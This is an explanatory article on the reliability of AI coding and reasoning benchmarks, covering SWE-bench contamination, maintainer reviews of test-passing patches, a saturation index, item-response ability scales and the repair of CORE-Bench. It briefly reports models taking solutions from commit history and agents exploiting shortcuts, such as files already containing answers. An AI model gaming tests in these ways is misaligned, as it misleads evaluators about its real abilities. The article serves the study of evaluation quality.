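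On Pro, some of the excess probably came from copying. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June because some models had taken the solution from the project's commit history, the record of every change to its code. A harness can prevent this by deleting all history after the date of the user's report and cutting off the network, as Epoch does in its runs of Verified.

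### OpenAI's stake in the result

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited. In February, The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that OpenAI might have a motive to retire a contaminated test, since contamination can make rivals' models look better than they are. But OpenAI began the audit with its own model, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which it was behind. Latent Space noted that even Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on Pro.

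By July OpenAI had more to gain from dropping Pro. Its coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on Pro in Artificial Analysis's tests, against 64 to 84 on the other benchmarks in the index. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, passing Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. OpenAI published its audit the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

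The case against Pro doesn't depend on OpenAI, because the LessWrong audit and Artificial Analysis's decision both came first. A commenter on the LessWrong post who had audited the whole set estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. The commenter reported the problems to Pro's code repository but got no reply.

### Patches that pass the tests but need more work

A patch can pass fair tests and still not be good enough to use. The 2025 *Research Update* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and found none that the projects could have accepted into their code without more work.

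Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so this is weak evidence about code that passes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that fixing each patch would take an average of 26 minutes. The developers had needed 1.3 hours for the average task, so the agent would still have saved them some work.

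METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a much larger study, and it uses tasks from Verified itself. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent.

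Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores. The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on a 68 percent rate from only 47 patches, which has a standard error of almost 7 percentage points. METR's error bars leave this out. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR expects better prompting would fix many of the problems.

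The maintainers also looked at patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This fits poorly with OpenAI's February audit. Both findings could be right, because an unfair test doesn't change the result when the patch is wrong anyway, and METR's maintainers came from just three of the 12 projects. But if unfair tests had caused a large share of the failures, the maintainers should have found more than one such task.

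### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. With each score, the publisher would report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, any checks for leaked solutions, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report a score for that part alone.

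A second score that counts only the sound tasks could separate models that tie on the full benchmark. Suppose two models each solve 400 of Verified's 500 tasks, but the first passes 31 of the 82 faulty tasks and the second passes none. On the 418 sound tasks, the first scores 88.3 percent and the second 95.7 percent.

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate this for real models because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not identify the tasks it judged faulty when it published its findings in 2026. In 2024, by contrast, it released the reviewers' ratings for every task they looked at.

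Ganhotra wants the same rule for the internal benchmarks that companies now report beside public ones in launch announcements. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1 percent on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5 percent for the previous model. It didn't say what the tasks were, how anyone had checked them, or how other companies' models scored.

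## Sixty benchmarks compared: detecting a ceiling and measuring past it

Engineers had to read individual tasks to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but saturation is easier to detect because it shows in the published scores. Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition of saturation into a number that anyone can calculate from a leaderboard, and applied it to 60 benchmarks, including HumanEval and MATH-500. They found 29 highly saturated, though that count depends heavily on one choice in the formula.

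Evaluators usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. Two 2026 studies instead tried to learn more from the old one by examining how models solve problems they all get right and by measuring things other than accuracy.

### The saturation index

The index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, both written as fractions:

E = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / E

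S = exp(−R²)

E is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, and R is that gap divided by E. If the gap is small compared with the error, R is close to 0 and the index S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of problems, n, whereas the usual formula for the error uses n itself. On MATH-500, the five best scores they use are 99.2 (o3), 99.0 (Grok 4), 98.3 (DeepSeek R1) and 98.2 (GLM-4.5 and Claude Opus 4). The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so E is √((0.0079 + 0.0177)/22.4), or 0.034. The gap of 0.010 between the first and fifth scores gives R = 0.30 and S = 0.92, which is very high saturation.

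With all 500 problems, E falls to 0.0072, R rises to 1.40 and S drops to 0.14, which counts as low. The table shows the same calculation for the other four benchmarks worked through in the study.

| Benchmark | Problems | Gap, first to fifth (points) | R and S with √n | R and S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11, 0.99 | 0.60, 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30, 0.92 | 1.40, 0.14 |
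| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51, 0.77 | 2.88, 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78, 0.55 | 4.15, 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23, 0.22 | 8.70, 0.00 |

A gap normally counts as statistically significant when R is above 1.96, which corresponds to an S of about 0.02. MATH-500 misses that threshold under both versions of the formula, so its first and fifth models are hard to tell apart. The choice of formula matters more for Humanity's Last Exam. With the square root, its gap of 11.4 points on 2,500 questions would not be significant, which is hard to believe.

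Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen problems to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny errors and look unsaturated. But larger tests do measure more precisely. A better argument for a larger error is that leaderboard scores come from different harnesses, and adding problems doesn't remove those differences. The study ranks o3 first at 99.2 percent. OpenAI measured it at 98.1 percent, which would rank below fifth, and Vals AI measured 94.6 percent on its own sample of MATH problems.

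The size of a test has little to do with how much scores vary between harnesses, so it would make more sense to add a fixed allowance for that variation to the ordinary sampling error. If differences between harnesses typically move each score by one point, S is 0.67 for MATH-500, while the gap on Humanity's Last Exam is still almost six standard errors wide.

Akhtar and colleagues also recalculated the index with other settings. The order of the benchmarks changed little, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, but many benchmarks moved between the five saturation bands. When the researchers used all the problems, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3 percent) stayed in the same band. Using all the problems can only lower S, so the other 49 must have moved to a lower band. Even comparing the first model with the third instead of the fifth left just 48.3 percent in the same band. The index is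 therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by saturation but poor for counting how many are saturated.

### Comparing models problem by problem

The formula for E assumes that the two models took separate tests. They answer the same problems, so counting only the problems on which they disagree gives a more precise comparison.

On MATH-500, a model that scores 99.2 percent fails 4 problems, and one that scores 98.2 percent fails 9. If the first model's 4 failures are all among the second's 9, their results differ on 5 problems, and the first model solves all 5. Two equally good models would produce such a one-sided split 6.25 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent significance threshold. If the models have no failures in common, their results differ on 13 problems, of which the first solves 9 and the second 4. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 27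 percent of the time. The same two scores can therefore be fairly good evidence of a difference or almost none, depending on how much the failures overlap, but leaderboards seldom publish problem-by-problem results.

Near the ceiling, even this method has few problems left to work with. Six disagreements, all in one model's favour, are the fewest that can reach the 5 percent level, which means a gap of 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 3.7 points on HumanEval. One run of HumanEval therefore can't separate a system with a perfect score from one that solves 159 of the 164 problems, or 97.0 percent.

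### What the sixty benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues took most of their benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties, along with its top five scores. Of the 29 highly saturated benchmarks, 14 were in the very high band.

S measures how close together the top scores are, but not whether they are near the ceiling, which the study's definition of saturation also requires. LiveBench has the highest S in the table, 0.99, but its top scores are about 79 percent. By the study's definition, that is stagnation rather than saturation, so the 29 may include other benchmarks on which models have stalled below the ceiling.

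*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) used the same index to compare types of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, although all but one were highly saturated. Majumdar suggests that perfect scores are impossible in writing because a prompt leaves out information that no model can recover, such as the reader's taste. Some of these plateaus may instead appear because many leaderboards are out of date and omit the newest models.

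Benchmarks with more problems were less saturated, partly because the formula includes n, the number of problems. For the same gap between scores, a test with sixteen times as many problems has twice the R.

**Age.** The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9 percent among those less than two years old and 54.5 percent among those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant. Age had a more consistent effect in a regression that included all the recorded properties, but 60 benchmarks is a small sample for separating so many influences. Akhtar and colleagues think developers gradually optimise for any fixed test, but their data are also consistent with the simpler explanation that models have had more time to improve.

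**Private test data.** Hiding the problems made no detectable difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it as a long-term defence. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95 percent interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks would run from 15 to 85 percent, so the comparison could miss even a large benefit. The advice is still sensible because private data prevents models from memorising answers but not from getting better, as the hardest tier of FrontierMath showed.

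Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age, but crowdsourced benchmarks tended to be older, which makes the two hard to compare. The researchers found no clear effect from using open-ended questions instead of multiple choice.

The study's top five scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 82.9 to 87.7 percent, and scores have since risen. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described GPQA as clearly saturated, along with many other reasoning tests in science, mathematics and coding. It argues that new benchmarks can no longer be text-only, quick to do, easy to grade and within the reach of human experts all at once.

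### One ability scale for easy and hard problems

Harder tests take time to build, and models may quickly saturate them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether older tests contain unused information. Two models may solve the same problem correctly in different ways, and their transcripts, the full records of their work, might show which model is stronger.

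To test this, the researchers needed a measure of ability that doesn't stop at the ceiling. They used item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty b for every problem, based on which models solved which problems. The chance that a model solves a problem is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly (for example, 1/4 with four options or 0 for a free-form answer), and a measures how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. When c = 0, a model whose ability equals the problem's difficulty succeeds half the time.

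The formula also shows why scores bunch together at the top. Suppose two models have abilities of 4 and 5, with a = 1 and c = 0. On problems of difficulty 0, they score 98.2 and 99.3 percent, close to the fifth- and first-place scores on MATH-500. On problems of difficulty 4.5, they score 38 and 62 percent. The difference in ability is easy to see only on the harder problems. If a model solves every problem, the scores alone set no upper limit on its ability, because a higher θ always fits a perfect result slightly better.

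The study has separate scales for science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. Each scale combines easy and hard benchmarks, so models from different years can share it even if no single benchmark suits them all. On the mathematics scale, GPT-4 from June 2023 has an ability of −1.85, DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 has 0.76 and Kimi K2.6 from early 2026 has 1.68. The benchmarks do not include HumanEval or MATH.

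### Predicting ability from correct solutions

The researchers worked through past results in half-year steps, treating a problem as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved it. They then tried to predict the abilities of eight new models from up to 100 of these problems, using only the correct solutions. They measured the models' true abilities on the remaining, harder problems.

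The best method used a language model as a judge:

1. The judge reads two correct solutions to the same problem and picks the one from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours the first or the second.
2. The researchers count how often each model wins. If a model wins w of n comparisons, its log odds are ln((w + 1)/(n − w + 1)).
3. Comparisons between older models, whose abilities are already known, show how much the log odds rise for each unit of ability. Call this k.
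4. A new model's estimated ability is the older model's ability plus the log odds divided by k. The final prediction is a weighted average over many older models and benchmarks, pulled slightly towards the older models' mean.

For example, suppose a new model wins 80 of 100 comparisons with an older model whose ability is 0.5, and k is 0.9. The log odds are ln(81/21) = 1.35, so the estimate is 0.5 + 1.35/0.9 = 2.0.

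The table gives the mean squared error over the 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline predicts that every new model will be as good as the average older one.

| Method | All fields | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| Length, word choice and number of tool calls | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
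| Embeddings of the solutions | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 |
| Judge rates one solution from 1 to 10 | 1.01 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Judge compares two solutions | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Comparing pairs cut the error to about a fifth of the baseline's, but the baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than the average old one. A forecast that extended the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

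The predictions are also too imprecise to rank models that are close in ability. In coding, an error of 0.14 means that a typical prediction was off by almost 0.4, while the eight models of early 2026 spanned only about one unit. The method could probably distinguish the best of these models from the worst, but not from the second best.

Pairwise judging, which is meant to replace outgrown benchmarks, was weakest in mathematics. It failed to beat the baseline there in three of the five half-years tested, including early 2026. The worst failure came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study improved in a new way. The judge underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, while the gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on the mathematics scale is about 2.2 units.

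One of the study's examples suggests that the judge responds to thoroughness. Two models correctly answered a physics question about a simple quantum system. The smaller one recalled a standard result, and the larger one, GLM-5.2, derived it. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's solution whichever came first and praised its rigour, but missed an error in the derivation. When it rated the solutions separately, it gave both 6 out of 10. Thoroughness does seem to correlate with ability at present, but if developers optimised for such a judge, a model could learn to write longer derivations without getting better at physics.

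The method also needs access to a model's reasoning, which companies often hide. Leaving it out raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Even with all reasoning hidden, the coding predictions beat the baseline for each of the six commercial models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### CORE-Bench after saturation

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) keeps a saturated benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, in use by measuring more than accuracy. In each of the benchmark's 45 tasks, an agent must reproduce a result from a scientific paper, given the paper's code and data but no instructions for running them.

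High scores made the benchmark's faults easier to find, because weak agents had rarely got far enough into a task to reach a wrong reference answer or discover a shortcut. The researchers read the agents' logs themselves and also checked them with language models. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts, such as a file that already contained the answer. They removed or repaired these and added ten new tasks, which left 39 in version 1.1.

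The corrected benchmark was still saturated. The best system scored 100 percent, and several others scored 97.4 percent, with one failure each. To check whether the skill carried over to other fields, the researchers wrote 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. Twelve agents scored between 84.2 and 100 percent on them. With only 19 tasks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 83 percent.

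Other measurements still separated the systems:

- **Cost.** GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4 percent, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60 percent less.
- **Reliability.** The researchers ran five agents five more times each. The most accurate was also the most consistent. On average, the agents succeeded 93 percent of the time but put their confidence at only 32 percent, and their confidence was no better than guessing at telling successes from failures.
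- **The program around the model.** GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9 percent in OpenAI's Codex program and 51.3 percent in another called CORE-Agent. The perfect score also came from CORE-Agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the base model.
- **Ways of working.** Agents that found and fixed the fault in a paper's code succeeded 95 percent of the time. Those that gave up on the code and rewrote it succeeded 68 percent of the time, though they may have done so mainly on harder tasks.

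Systems with equal scores also failed on different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 32 with a third program, OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 tasks. The two systems had only one failure in common, about as many as chance would produce, and together they solved 38 tasks.

Finally, the researchers tested whether an agent helps people reproduce results from papers. Five of them tried this with 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Sessions without the agent took an estimated 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of those sessions hit the three-hour limit and no session with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work. However, the participants were themselves authors on the study, and nobody checked whether the reproduced results were correct.

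This is a more useful account of the agents than a column of scores between 97 and 100 percent, but the new fields and the human experiment both needed tasks that weren't in the old benchmark. The ceiling also limits some of the extra measurements. For example, an agent that fails one task in 39 provides almost no evidence about whether it can recognise its own failures.

### When rankings can be trusted

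Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, accepts most criticisms of them but argues that they have worked because they rank models correctly, even when the scores mean little outside the test. He makes this argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

In image recognition, a model's accuracy often changes from one set of images to another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models usually stays the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to be as different as possible from the standard ImageNet set while matching its size. When they trained the main ImageNet models on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

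Hardt thinks this defence is weaker for language models. The ImageNet models were all trained on the same images, whereas each language model has its own, mostly unknown, training data. One may rank higher only because it was trained more for the test, as Qwen2.5 probably was for MATH-500. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they are meant to test similar skills. It proposes giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. In the 2025 version of the paper, one underlying factor explained 85 percent of the variation in scores between models, which supports the idea of a single ability scale.

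Giving every model the same preparation doesn't make a ranking reliable when the leading models already solve 98 or 99 percent of the problems, because more practice brings their scores even closer together. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that a leaderboard's ranking becomes less reliable as the leading models bunch together, however good the benchmark is. The top five scores on MATH-500 have a standard deviation of 0.48 points. Sampling error alone would produce a spread of about 0.53 points among five equally good models if their failures were unrelated, so the order of the top five could be entirely due to chance.

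The ranking of models can also depend on the program that runs them. In CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 19 more tasks than GPT-5.4. In OpenCode, where GPT-5.4 was set to a higher effort, Claude Opus 4.6 solved one fewer.

MATH-500 can't rank the models at the top of its leaderboard, but it can still separate weaker ones. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, the larger of two small DeepSeek models solved about 46 more problems than the other, far more than chance would produce.
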